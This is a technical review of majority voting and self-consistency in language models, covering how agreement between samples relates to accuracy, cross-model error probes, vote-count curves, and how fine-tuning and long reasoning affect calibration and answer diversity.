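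A few wrong answer keys can account for many of a model's apparent high-agreement errors. Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions have a wrong key, and a model gives the true answer to 25 of them in every sample. If it also makes 25 real high-agreement errors on the other questions, half of its apparent high-agreement errors are spurious. Better models make fewer real errors but not fewer spurious ones, because they give the true answer more reliably.

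Faulty answer keys could therefore account for part of the flat trend that Tan and colleagues found. They reviewed 300 gradings by hand and found one mistake, but a grader that correctly compares answers with the key will still mark a right answer wrong if the key is wrong. Before counting high-agreement errors, an evaluator should have an expert check those questions.

### Checking with a second model

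Tan and colleagues also propose a detector that uses a second model. They found that a model's high-agreement errors were often specific to that model. Llama-3.1-70B made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a high-agreement error. This is compatible with Ding's results, because Ding looked only at questions that both models missed.

Their cross-model probe works in four steps:

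1. The software feeds the question and the first model's answer into a second model, called the verifier.
2. A probe trained on the verifier's internal state gives the answer an error score, s_V.
3. A probe trained on the first model's own internal state gives a second score, s_M.
4. The final score is (1 − λ)·s_M + λ·s_V, where λ is the weight that worked best on separate validation data.

With Qwen2.5-7B as the first model, its own probe had an AUROC of 0.825 on high-agreement errors in SciQ. The gain depended on the verifier:

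| Verifier | λ | AUROC, verifier's probe alone | AUROC, combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.50 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.00 | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.85 | 0.874 | 0.879 |

The large verifiers did nearly as well alone as in combination with the first model, and for Qwen2.5-72B the best weighting gave the first model no weight. Much of the gain there may come from the verifier having learned more of the answers than the first model. The results with small verifiers are better evidence that adding a second model helps, because neither probe alone matched the combined score.

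In the main experiments, on four models and two question sets, adding the verifier raised the AUROC on high-agreement errors by 0.015 to 0.082. When the researchers trained the probes on one question set and tested them on the other, the gain was 0.05 to 0.10. High-agreement errors remained harder to detect than scattered ones in every case.

The method needs only one pass through the verifier, whereas checking agreement with a second model would require many new samples. But it needs answers marked right or wrong for training, and access to the models' internal states, which most commercial services don't provide. A developer who uses such a service could still run the verifier's probe alone, since that probe needs only the text of the question and answer. The verifier is least likely to help when it would make the same mistake itself.

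## How the link between agreement and accuracy changes with difficulty

High-agreement errors occur in the extreme case of a hard question, when a model gives the same wrong answer in nearly every sample. More often, a wrong answer is the most common but the model still gives the right one in some samples. A single sample then has some chance of being correct, but a vote over many samples will almost always pick the wrong answer.

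### Hard for people and hard for a model

Difficulty ratings usually describe how hard a question is for people, and are a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. *RIDE* (2025) estimated the difficulty of 2,000 maths questions from the answers of 35 models. The rank correlation between this estimate and a rating based on human competitors was only 0.34. Similarly, *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), an analysis of how well models grade short answers, found that the questions on which human graders disagreed most weren't reliably the ones that models graded worst.

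Asking a model how hard a question is doesn't solve the problem. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), the rank correlation between a model's difficulty estimates and how hard the questions were for people was 0.34 for GPT-5 and 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1.

For voting, the relevant measure of difficulty is single-sample accuracy, the probability that one sample from a given model is correct on a given question. An evaluator can estimate it by drawing many samples and comparing them with an answer key. The same question can be hard for one model and easy for another.

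### Gains and losses along the scale

When only two answers are possible, single-sample accuracy determines what voting does:

| Chance that one sample is correct | Vote of 5, % correct | Vote of 25, % correct | Change from 1 sample to 25, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | <0.1 | −5 |
| 0.20 | 5.8 | <0.1 | −20 |
| 0.40 | 31.7 | 15.4 | −25 |
| 0.50 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 68.3 | 84.6 | +25 |
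| 0.80 | 94.2 | >99.9 | +20 |
| 0.95 | 99.9 | >99.9 | +5 |

Majority voting changes accuracy little on questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, because there are few errors to correct or few correct samples to lose. It raises accuracy most when the correct answer is the most common one but far from certain, and lowers it most when a wrong answer leads by a similar margin.

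*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) shows majority voting lowering accuracy on items that a model usually gets wrong. GPT-OSS-120B judged nine times whether a coding agent's work met each item on a checklist. On 19.8% of the items, fewer than half of its verdicts were correct. On these items, a single verdict was right 10.5% of the time, a majority vote of three 6.5%, a vote of five 4.4% and a vote of nine 0%. The vote of nine had to be wrong every time because the researchers selected these items using the same nine verdicts.

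With more than two possible answers, the break-even point for voting is the probability of the most likely wrong answer, which can be well below one half. The gain from voting can therefore keep growing as questions get harder, until a wrong answer becomes more likely than the correct one. *More Agents Is All You Need* (2024) raised the difficulty of its test problems in steps from 10 to 400 on its own scale and found that the relative gain from voting was largest at 100 and 200 and smaller at 400.

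Agreement also limits how much voting can change a model's accuracy. If the winning answer has an average vote share of 0.89, a randomly chosen sample differs from the winner 11% of the time, so the vote can be at most 11 percentage points more or less accurate than a single sample. Voting can change accuracy only when samples disagree on the same question. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) separates this disagreement from differences in difficulty between questions.

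Actual gains are usually well below such limits. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) used a model's average accuracy and the correlation between its samples to calculate the largest possible change. Across 65 combinations of model and task, the observed change averaged between 11% and 21% of that limit, depending on the task.

### Two tests with different kinds of wrong answer

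Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, reanalysed the samples that Ding's students drew from OpenAI's gpt-4.1 models. Their figures allow a comparison of single samples with votes of 50. The last column gives the accuracy of the winning answer in roughly the top fifth of results by vote share:

| Model and test | One sample, % correct | Vote of 50, % correct | Vote of 50 with highest shares, % correct |
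|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1, AIME | 12.3 | 16.7 | 42 |
| nano, AIME | 16.3 | 22.9 | 59 |
| mini, AIME | 26.0 | 30.6 | 74 |
| mini with chain of thought, AIME | 37.5 | 44.2 | 83 |
| nano, GPQA | 38.5 | 40.2 | 55 |
| gpt-4.1, GPQA | 47.4 | 48.0 | 59 |
| mini, GPQA | 49.2 | 51.6 | 74 |
| mini with chain of thought, GPQA | 55.0 | 58.1 | 83 |

AIME was harder than GPQA for every model, but voting improved accuracy by 4.4 to 6.7 points on AIME and only 0.6 to 3.1 on GPQA. Accuracy also rose more with agreement on AIME. Mini's vote was right on 31% of AIME results and 52% of GPQA results overall, but on 74% of both in the group with the highest agreement. On GPQA that group contained only unanimous results, while on AIME it included some that were not unanimous.

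The likely reason is that wrong answers can be spread across far more values on AIME, but the two tests also differ in subject and difficulty, so the data can't separate these causes.

Zhang and colleagues also grouped the questions by single-sample accuracy. In a group where nano was right in about 13% of its GPQA samples, voting lowered its accuracy by 9 points. When mini used chain of thought, voting lowered its accuracy from 5% to 0% on its hardest GPQA group. Without chain of thought, voting lowered mini's accuracy by about 1 point in a group where it was right 24% of the time, a drop that could be due to chance.

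### Losses on most questions, gains on average

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured the change question by question. He drew 64 samples at a temperature of 0.7 for each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions from two small models without reasoning training, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. He formed his hypotheses on 47 questions and registered them before testing the other 151. These are the results for all 198:

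| Model | One sample, % correct | Vote of 64, % correct | Questions where voting lowered accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.2 | 36.9 | 56.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 27.3 | 31.3 | 65.7 |

Voting raised both models' average accuracy even though it lowered their accuracy on most questions, because the gains per question were larger than the losses. As an invented example, suppose a single Qwen sample had a 0.20 chance of being correct on the 56.6% of questions where voting lowered accuracy. Voting would reduce that chance to zero, lowering overall accuracy by 11.3 points. To match Qwen's totals, a single sample would then need a 0.62 chance on the 36.9% of questions where voting raised accuracy. Raising that chance to 1 would add 14.0 points, for a net gain of 2.7 points.

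The percentage of questions on which voting lowers accuracy adds little information beyond the model's accuracy. Bahuguna compared the vote of all 64 samples with the average accuracy of the same samples. On nearly every question, the vote is either right or wrong, so a question counts as a loss if the vote is wrong and at least one sample was right. Qwen's vote was wrong on about 125 questions, and 112 of those counted as losses. Qwen never answered the other 13 or so correctly. The percentage also doesn't reflect the size of each loss, so a fall from 2% to zero counts the same as Qwen's worst loss of 47 points.

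For the same reason, his registered prediction that voting would hurt accuracy on at least 33% of the questions was easy to meet. Almost any vote that was wrong on a third of a hard test would meet it. On the 151 held-out questions, voting hurt Qwen's accuracy on 60.3%, but its average accuracy was 31.8% with or without voting.

Leading models in 2026 score near the ceiling on GPQA Diamond, so they would lose on far fewer of these questions. The results apply to questions that are hard for the model being tested, and a stronger model would show losses this common only on harder questions.

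### High agreement on the same questions

Vote share was a weak guide to correctness in this experiment:

| Vote share | Qwen, questions | Qwen, winning answer correct, % | Llama, questions | Llama, winning answer correct, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to below 0.50 | 56 | 33.9 | 79 | 30.4 |
| 0.50 to below 0.75 | 83 | 27.7 | 84 | 33.3 |
| 0.75 to 1.00 | 59 | 52.5 | 35 | 28.6 |

Qwen's answers were more reliable only in the group with the highest agreement, and nearly half of those were still wrong. Llama's answers were least accurate in that group, at 28.6%, but that is only 10 of 35 questions, with a 95% interval of about 16% to 45%. The data therefore show no benefit from agreement for Llama, but they don't establish that more agreement made its answers worse. Random guessing scores 25% on this test, so Llama had little knowledge for voting to draw on.

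Bahuguna also tested using agreement to choose which questions get a full vote. The procedure drew eight samples and accepted the most common answer if at least six samples gave it. Otherwise it took a vote of 64 samples. Qwen's accuracy was 36.8% with an average of 40.4 samples per question, and Llama's was 31.2% with 45.6. Both were within about 0.1 percentage points of the full vote. None of the 22 versions he tried, with different sample counts and cutoffs, did meaningfully better.

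The procedure could save samples but had little chance of improving accuracy, because it chose between two votes by the same model, and both favoured the same leading answer. On a question where a wrong answer leads, returning a single random sample is better because it has some chance of being right. A router that knew the answer key and chose the best number of samples for each question scored 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama. Those figures are too high because the same samples were used to choose the number and to measure the result. Bahuguna estimates the realistic improvement over a single sample at 10 to 12 points for Qwen and 11 to 14 for Llama. To capture any of that improvement beyond what voting gains, a developer needs a signal that the leading answer is wrong, and a high vote share doesn't provide one.

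The model's own probabilities didn't reliably distinguish correct answers from wrong ones either. In a second set of 12,672 samples from Qwen, Bahuguna compared the probability of the chosen option letter with that of the next most likely letter. Samples that disagreed with the winning answer still typically favoured their own letter by odds of more than 700 million to one. Across all questions, 82.0% of correct samples and 76.2% of wrong ones had odds above about 22,000 to one. Among samples for the same question, there was no detectable difference between correct and wrong ones. The text before the answer letter had apparently already settled the choice.

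### Accuracy that rises and then falls

A test usually contains questions on both sides of the break-even point. Extra votes raise accuracy on one side and lower it on the other, at different speeds, so overall accuracy can rise and then fall as a developer adds votes. In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) found this pattern with GPT-3.5 on both high-school physics questions and AVERITEC, a set of 500 claims that each receive one of four verdicts.

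One study defines a question as hard if some wrong answer is more probable than the correct one, and easy if the correct answer is the most probable. In one of its easy examples, the correct verdict had a probability of 67%. In a hard one, the correct verdict had a probability of 34% and a wrong verdict had 56%. Taking more votes improved accuracy on the easy questions and reduced it on the hard ones.

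One of their simulated cases has easy questions with a 0.85 chance of a correct sample and hard ones with 0.40. If 60 questions in 100 are easy and each has two possible answers, the results are:

| Votes | Easy questions, % correct | Hard questions, % correct | All questions, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0 | 40.0 | 67.0 |
| 3 | 93.9 | 35.2 | 70.4 |
| 5 | 97.3 | 31.7 | 71.1 |
| 7 | 98.8 | 29.0 | 70.9 |
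| 25 | 100.0 | 15.4 | 66.2 |
| 101 | 100.0 | 2.1 | 60.8 |

The formula for the effect of two extra votes, given with Condorcet's theorem, explains the turn. After many votes, each further pair changes accuracy by roughly 4q(1 − q) times as much as the pair before it, where q is the single-sample accuracy. That factor is 0.51 for the easy questions and 0.96 for the hard ones, so accuracy on the easy questions soon levels off, while accuracy on the hard ones keeps falling for much longer.

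Accuracy can fall and then rise as the number of votes grows if the chance of a correct sample is closer to one half on the easy questions than on the hard ones. For example, if a single sample is correct with probability 0.65 on 50 questions and 0.10 on another 50, majority voting lowers accuracy from 37.5% with one vote to 37.3% with three. Accuracy then climbs towards 50% with more votes.

For two groups of questions, Chen and colleagues give a formula for the best number of votes:

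K* = 2 ln[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / ln[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))]

Here α is the fraction of easy questions, and p₁ and p₂ are the single-sample accuracies on easy and hard ones. The mixture in the table gives 5.2, which matches the peak at five votes. (Their theorem on when a peak occurs reverses the condition on α. It predicts a steady rise for this mixture, which contradicts both the arithmetic and their own simulations.)

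### Predicting the curve from a few samples

In practice, nobody knows the groups in advance, and the average accuracy of one vote doesn't determine how accuracy changes as votes are added. Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, plots five mixtures of questions with two possible answers. A single vote is right 75% of the time on each mixture. As votes are added, accuracy stays level on one, falls on another, rises slowly on a third, rises and then falls on a fourth, and dips before passing its starting point on the fifth.

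Under majority voting, questions with single-sample accuracies of q and 1 − q cancel each other out, so a test with equal numbers of questions at 0.8 and 0.2 has 50% accuracy for any odd number of votes. How accuracy changes with the number of votes depends only on the difference between the numbers of questions at q and at 1 − q. As votes are added, further changes depend more on this difference for values of q near one half. Liu constructs a mixture of questions whose overall accuracy changes direction infinitely often as votes are added, although accuracy on each question moves in only one direction.

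With five samples per question and an answer key, a developer can estimate the accuracy of majority voting with one, three and five votes. But Liu proves that two sets of questions can produce identical five-sample results and still differ in accuracy at seven votes. Testing more questions makes the estimates for up to five votes more precise but doesn't remove this uncertainty. To extrapolate, she has to assume something about the mixture of question difficulties or the shape of the curve, as Chen and colleagues did when they fitted a curve to results with 2 to 100 samples. Their curve closely matched the accuracy they observed on AVERITEC.

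Bahuguna rebuilt an estimator of this kind to choose the number of votes from 4, 8 or 16 samples per question. He first reported that it beat a simple baseline at 4 and 8 samples. He withdrew both claims after repeating the test with 20 different random draws, because the advantage met his standard in only 8 draws at 4 samples and 14 draws at 8 samples.

His data also show that a mixture of easy and hard questions doesn't guarantee a peak. Qwen's single-sample accuracy varied 25.5 times as much across the GPQA questions as it would have if the questions were all equally hard. Yet on the 151 held-out questions, its accuracy stayed within about half a point at every number of votes from 1 to 64.

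## What fine-tuning and step-by-step reasoning do to agreement

The two small models in Bahuguna's experiment had no training in long reasoning. Most current systems have had far more post-training, which follows the initial stage of learning to predict text, and many write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer. Either difference could affect how strongly agreement between samples is evidence that an answer is correct.

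Post-training takes several forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In preference tuning, people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to write the kind they prefer. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a separate reward model to predict those preferences, then adjusts the language model to get higher scores from it. The reward can also come from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer to a maths problem matches the answer key.

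Training for reward could plausibly make samples agree more without making the most common answer more accurate. Suppose that on some type of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%, and the model can't tell which is right on a given question. Supervised training on correct answers teaches it to give A in about 60% of samples, so A's vote share is close to its accuracy. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, answering in those proportions earns an average of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 per question, while always answering A earns 0.60. Training for reward pushes the model towards giving A in every sample. A is still right 60% of the time, but its vote share is now 1.0.

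Most of the experiments on post-training measured stated confidence or token probabilities, and neither has to change when vote share does. For example, half of a model's chains of reasoning might end in 12 and half in 15. Each answer's vote share would then be 0.5, even if the model gave its answer at the end of each chain a token probability of 0.99 and, if asked, said it was 90% sure.

### Preference tuning and stated confidence

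OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 compared the model's calibration before and after preference tuning. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, cite it for the finding that preference tuning worsens calibration even when accuracy improves. They also checked the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none included calibration results.

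Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, compared published versions of two models from before and after preference tuning. They prompted each version to answer questions from CommonsenseQA and then rate its confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings were spread over the scale before tuning and clustered at the top after it.

They suspected the reward models. To test this, they made two copies of each answer, added a random high score (7 to 10) to one and a random low score (0 to 3) to the other, and compared the rewards. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, whether or not people had preferred the answer itself.

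This bias may not be the main cause of the overconfidence. When Leng and colleagues did their own preference tuning, the standard method generally raised accuracy but made stated confidence less reliable. None of the training prompts included a request for a confidence score, so the reward model had little chance to reward high scores directly. It may also have favoured a confident tone, but the test with added scores doesn't show that.

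One remedy retrains the reward model to prefer high stated confidence on good answers and low stated confidence on bad ones. On GSM8K with Llama3-8B, it lowered the calibration error by 6.44 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.73 points. This changes the confidence a model states, but the samples behind a vote could agree just as much as before.

### Token probabilities after three kinds of tuning

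Van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, measured the probabilities of the answer tokens under greedy decoding. When they further trained two small, already preference-tuned models using reinforcement learning with an outside reward model, calibration error on GSM8K rose from 42.9 to 51.2 points for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 12.2 to 17.8 for Gemma 2 2B.

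But accuracy also fell, by 6.9 and 3.1 points. If an overconfident model becomes less accurate and stays equally confident, its calibration error grows by the same amount, so lost accuracy could account for more than half of the increase in both models. In another version, the reward model learned to prefer the answers the language model was most confident in. The calibration error stayed about level, at 41.9 and 12.5 points, and accuracy rose, although this training might be expected to make overconfidence worse.

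A more direct comparison comes from Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*. They tuned one model, Qwen3-4B, in three ways on the same data from seven tasks. For multiple-choice questions, confidence was the probability of the chosen option relative to all the options. For open questions, they used self-verification and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". These are the averages over the seven tasks:

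| Version of Qwen3-4B | Correct, % | AUROC | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2 | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0 | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6 | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 81.3 | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Direct preference optimisation trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Xie and colleagues claim in their abstract that this method and reinforcement learning made confidence less reliable. Compared with the starting model, though, both lowered the calibration error, and only preference optimisation lowered the AUROC. They attribute the lower calibration error to the gain in accuracy, because the gap between confidence and accuracy narrows if an overconfident model becomes more accurate without becoming more confident.

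The starting model had also been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show what that training did the first time. The experiment is better evidence that supervised fine-tuning can repair the damage. Even that result may not generalize, since the training data covered the same seven tasks and included practice in judging answers.

Before supervised fine-tuning, the model's confidence was almost always near zero or near one. Xie and colleagues had the software look up documents whenever confidence fell below a cutoff. For the starting model, raising the cutoff from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with a lookup only from 25.0% to 30.6%, so 5.6% of its scores lay between those values. After fine-tuning, the same change increased the share from 1.6% to 83.5%, so a developer could control how often the software looked up documents by adjusting the cutoff.

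### Fewer branches after reinforcement learning

Sampling shows a related narrowing. *BODHI* (Saha, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares models trained on a stronger model's written reasoning ("distilled" models) with models trained by reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers. For Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, it adds reinforcement learning to the distilled model itself, so the difference between the two versions comes from that stage.

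For each of 235 AIME questions, one study collected about 90 solutions from several leading models and kept those with a correct final answer. It split these solutions into steps and used a language model to merge steps with the same meaning. This produced a tree for each question, in which the branches at any point are different ways to continue.

At each branching point, they measured how strongly a model preferred one continuation over another. They took the geometric mean of the token probabilities in each continuation, scaled the two means to add up to one, and computed the entropy, which is lower when the preference is stronger. For example, means of 0.6 and 0.3 scale to 0.67 and 0.33 and give an entropy of 0.64, while means of 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.50.

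Entropy between continuations with different meanings was lower after reinforcement learning than after distillation in all four model families. In three of the four, it fell more than entropy between different wordings of the same step, so the loss of variety was not only in style.

The researchers then sampled 128 continuations from each of 200 starting points. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B produced an average of 2.3 fewer distinct continuations and Gemma-3-12B produced 8.0 fewer. The share of the most common continuation rose by 3 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 7 for Gemma-3-12B.

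A maze test helps separate useful narrowing from harmful narrowing. Qwen3-8B solved 13.0% of the mazes after reinforcement learning and 7.6% after distillation alone. When the software blocked illegal moves for both versions, the distilled one solved 62.6% and the reinforcement-learning one 39.2%. Reinforcement learning had taught the model to avoid walls but also made it try fewer legal routes. In mathematics, reinforcement learning made models 4 to 29 percentage points better at recovering from a misleading step inserted into their reasoning.

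These results weaken Wang and colleagues' comparison of agreement between samples to agreement between several ways of thinking, because ten samples that follow one route are closer to a single way of thinking. They don't show that vote shares rise, because different continuations can lead to the same final answer and the trees contain no solutions that ended in a wrong answer.

### The same weights with reasoning on and off

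Althoubi measured final answers, including the wrong ones. Qwen3 models have a setting that turns a long reasoning stage on or off without changing their weights, the numbers learned in training. Althoubi ran Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B both ways on 1,171 questions, with eight samples per question at a temperature of 0.6. The questions came from MATH-500, AIME, GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and AMC, another American school mathematics contest.

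The main measure is the collision index, the probability that two wrong answers to the same question, drawn at random from the samples, are identical. If n samples are wrong and n_a of them give the wrong answer a, then

C = Σ_a n_a(n_a − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Suppose the correct answer is 12, and the eight samples are 12, 12, 15, 15, 15, 15, 9 and 20. Six are wrong and four of those are 15, so C = (4 × 3)/(6 × 5) = 0.4, and the vote returns 15. If the six wrong answers had all been different, C would be 0 and the correct answer would win with only two votes. If all six had been 15, C would be 1. Althoubi averaged C over questions with at least two wrong samples.

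The table shows the index next to the percentage of questions that the model mostly got wrong, meaning that no more than three of the eight samples were correct:

| Benchmark and model size | Collision index, reasoning off | Collision index, reasoning on | Mostly wrong, reasoning off, % | Mostly wrong, reasoning on, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, 8B | 0.379 | 0.509 | 11.4 | 3.4 |
| MATH-500, 32B | 0.297 | 0.487 | 11.8 | 3.0 |
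| AIME, 8B | 0.141 | 0.263 | 79.8 | 17.0 |
| AIME, 32B | 0.096 | 0.193 | 78.7 | 13.9 |
| AMC, 8B | 0.218 | 0.253 | 30.5 | 6.0 |
| AMC, 32B | 0.163 | 0.594 | 31.4 | 4.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, 8B | 0.650 | 0.771 | 47.0 | 33.9 |
| GPQA Diamond, 32B | 0.609 | 0.744 | 38.8 | 27.3 |
| MMLU-Pro, 8B | 0.601 | 0.748 | 21.4 | 15.0 |
| MMLU-Pro, 32B | 0.590 | 0.771 | 18.6 | 11.4 |

With reasoning on, the collision index was higher in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.133. The percentage of mostly wrong questions fell in all ten, from an average of 36.9% to 13.6%.

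If the setting had no effect and the ten comparisons were independent, the probability that all ten would favour reasoning would be 1 in 1,024. The comparisons aren't fully independent, because they involve only two models answering the same questions. Althoubi therefore puts more weight on each model showing the same pattern on all five benchmarks.

The index also covers different questions with reasoning on and off. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B got at least two samples wrong on 117 questions with reasoning off and on only 25 with it on. The 25 are probably harder, and harder questions might produce more uniform errors. When Althoubi kept only questions with at least two wrong samples in both conditions, the index was still higher with reasoning on in all nine comparisons that had enough questions, by a median of 0.124. The tenth comparison, AMC with the larger model, has the largest gap in the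 table but is the least reliable because it had only seven such questions. Most of the nine gaps, taken individually, could be due to chance.

Qwen3-8B gave 522 distinct answers on MATH-500 with reasoning off and 339 with it on, which Althoubi presents as a loss of diversity. But the number of wrong samples also fell, from about 620 of 4,000 to about 170. This makes the evidence weaker than it looks, because fewer errors alone would produce fewer distinct answers.

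### Why voting still helps about as much

A vote of eight removed about the same share of Qwen3-8B's errors on MATH-500 with reasoning on as with it off, although more concentrated errors should make voting less useful. It raised accuracy from 84.4% to 89.4% with reasoning off, removing 32% of the errors, and from 94.8% to 96.4% with reasoning on, removing 31%. The gain in percentage points was about three times as large with reasoning off because there were more errors to remove.

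Althoubi attributes this to two effects that roughly cancel. Reasoning makes errors less scattered on questions where scattered errors would have let the correct answer win, but it also leaves far fewer such questions. The balance varies by benchmark. Across all eight models in the study, including Gemma and Olmo models, voting removed a quarter of the errors on MATH-500 with or without reasoning. On the other four benchmarks, it removed 16% of the reasoning models' errors and 9% of the other models' errors.

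The harm from concentration should be clearest on questions where one, two or three of the eight samples were correct. On these, the correct answer won the vote 13.0% of the time for Qwen3-8B with reasoning off and 6.7% with it on. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 20.1% and 14.9%. Both drops fit the explanation, but there were too few such questions with reasoning on to confirm it.

With reasoning on, vote share was also a slightly worse guide to correctness. Over the four benchmarks other than MATH-500, its AUROC fell from 0.869 to 0.805 for the smaller model and from 0.893 to 0.830 for the larger one. For Qwen3-8B, it fell from 0.852 to 0.723 on MMLU-Pro but barely changed on GPQA Diamond (0.735 to 0.742). A lower AUROC doesn't make a high-agreement answer less likely to be correct, because the model is right more often with reasoning on.

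In Althoubi's combination of six confidence signals, the weight on the answer's token probability for Qwen3-8B was positive with reasoning off and negative with it on. Althoubi interprets this as a sign that high probability predicts a wrong answer once the model has reasoned. The weight alone doesn't show that, because it also depends on the other five signals. A useful signal can get a negative weight if it overlaps with agreement, which had by far the largest weight in most of the models.

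### What the switch isolates

Turning the reasoning setting on or off changes whether the model writes a long chain of reasoning. The training is the same in both conditions, so the experiment can't show whether reinforcement learning or preference tuning made samples agree more. To find out, someone would have to sample final answers from versions of a model saved before and after each training stage, as Saha and colleagues did with continuations.

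Qwen3-8B still reasoned with the setting off, so the comparison is between shorter and much longer reasoning. It wrote an average of 1,674 tokens per question with the setting off and 7,066 with it on. On AIME, the averages were 5,005 and 16,058.

Althoubi argues that a preference for certain option positions can't explain the rise on multiple-choice tests, because the weights and prompt stay the same. A longer reasoning chain could still change how much position matters, and shuffling the options would test that.

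Althoubi also claims to explain why agreement failed to identify wrong answers in Bahuguna's experiment. Bahuguna had left the cause open after trying to switch reasoning on and off in a commercially hosted model whose provider accepted the setting but ignored it. Althoubi argues that reasoning concentrates the errors, but Bahuguna's models didn't have a long reasoning stage, so that can't be why their errors clustered.

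Althoubi's own figures suggest a simpler explanation, that one wrong option on a hard science question can attract a model even without a long chain of reasoning. If wrong answers on GPQA Diamond were spread evenly over the three wrong options, the collision index would be 0.33. The four models tested without a reasoning stage had values from 0.609 to 0.722, so their errors were already concentrated. Reasoning added 0.12 to 0.14 in the Qwen3 models.

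### Reasoning past the natural end

Longer reasoning can also make a model's answers vary more. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) forced models to continue reasoning after they would normally have stopped. Whenever a model tried to end its reasoning, the software replaced the ending with the word "Wait". They then sampled several final answers from the extended chain and calculated the entropy of those answers.

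With a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, the entropy rose from 0.23 at the usual average length of 385 tokens to 2.79 at 6,136 tokens. Accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% at about 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000. On MATH-500, accuracy rose 1.5 points from 83.2% as the entropy rose from 0.02 to 0.12, then fell to 78.3% as the entropy reached 3.0.

Ghosal and colleagues explain the rise and fall with two bell curves, one for the model's answers and one for the reward. If the centres are far apart, spreading the answers out at first brings some of them closer to the reward, but spreading them further scatters them too widely. The average reward peaks when the two variances add up to the square of the distance between the centres. This works as an analogy, but a maths answer that is nearly right gets no reward. The data would also fit a different explanation, in which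 the model abandons correct answers when the software keeps prompting it to reconsider.

Their entropy measures the spread of answers drawn after one finished chain, whereas a vote compares answers from separate chains. Low entropy is weak evidence about vote share, since two chains can each be settled on a different answer. The low entropy at the usual length therefore doesn't support the finding that reasoning concentrates answers, though Althoubi reads it that way. High entropy is more informative, because differences between chains can only add to it. The entropy of answers from separate chains must be at least as high as the average entropy of answers drawn after a single chain, so forcing a model to reason for much longer should spread the votes as well.

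Ghosal and colleagues also compared one very long chain of reasoning with a plurality vote among several ordinary ones, using 16,000 tokens per GSM8K question for each method. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was about 12 points less accurate with the long chain than with one chain of its usual length, and about 10 points more accurate with the vote.

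## Sources of diversity among the votes

Agreement between voters is stronger evidence when they could have made different mistakes. Ten samples from one model with one prompt differ only in their random draws, so their agreement rules out little more than an unlucky draw. An evaluator can change other things between votes, and each change exposes the errors that depend on it:

| What changes between votes | Errors it can expose | Errors that usually survive |
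|---|---|---|
| Random draws, more so at a higher temperature | Arithmetic slips, an unlucky opening step | A wrong answer that most chains reach |
| Wording of the prompt | A misreading that one phrasing invites | False beliefs |
| Order of the options | A preference for a position or letter | A preference for what an option says |
| Language | Misreadings and gaps specific to one language | Mistakes the model makes in every language |
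| Method of solution | A faulty step in one method | A misread question |
| Model | Gaps and habits of one model | Misconceptions that models share, faulty questions |

### Temperature

Raising the temperature never changes which token is most likely at a given step, but it can change which final answer is most common, because an answer's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the chains that lead to it. Suppose a model can open a solution in three ways, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 at a temperature of 1. The most likely opening always leads to a wrong answer and the other two to the correct one, so the two answers tie. The wrong answer's probability is 0.67 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.41 at a temperature of 2, where the correct answer is more common.

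*Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* found that as the temperature rose, single samples became less accurate, but a vote over a very large number of samples became more accurate, often doing best near a temperature of 1. The benefit is smaller for a developer who can draw only a few samples.

*Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (2026) tried sampling on 181 questions that its models had failed at a temperature near zero. With five samples at a temperature of 0.7, the vote of GPT-OSS-20B was right on 23.2% of them, and at least one sample was right on 33.2%. Among 15 attempts pooled from three models, at least one was right on 46.4%. The researchers took this as a sign that other models add variety that temperature can't. But the pool had three times as many attempts, so 15 samples from GPT-OSS-20B alone would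 have been a fairer comparison.

### Prompts, option order and method

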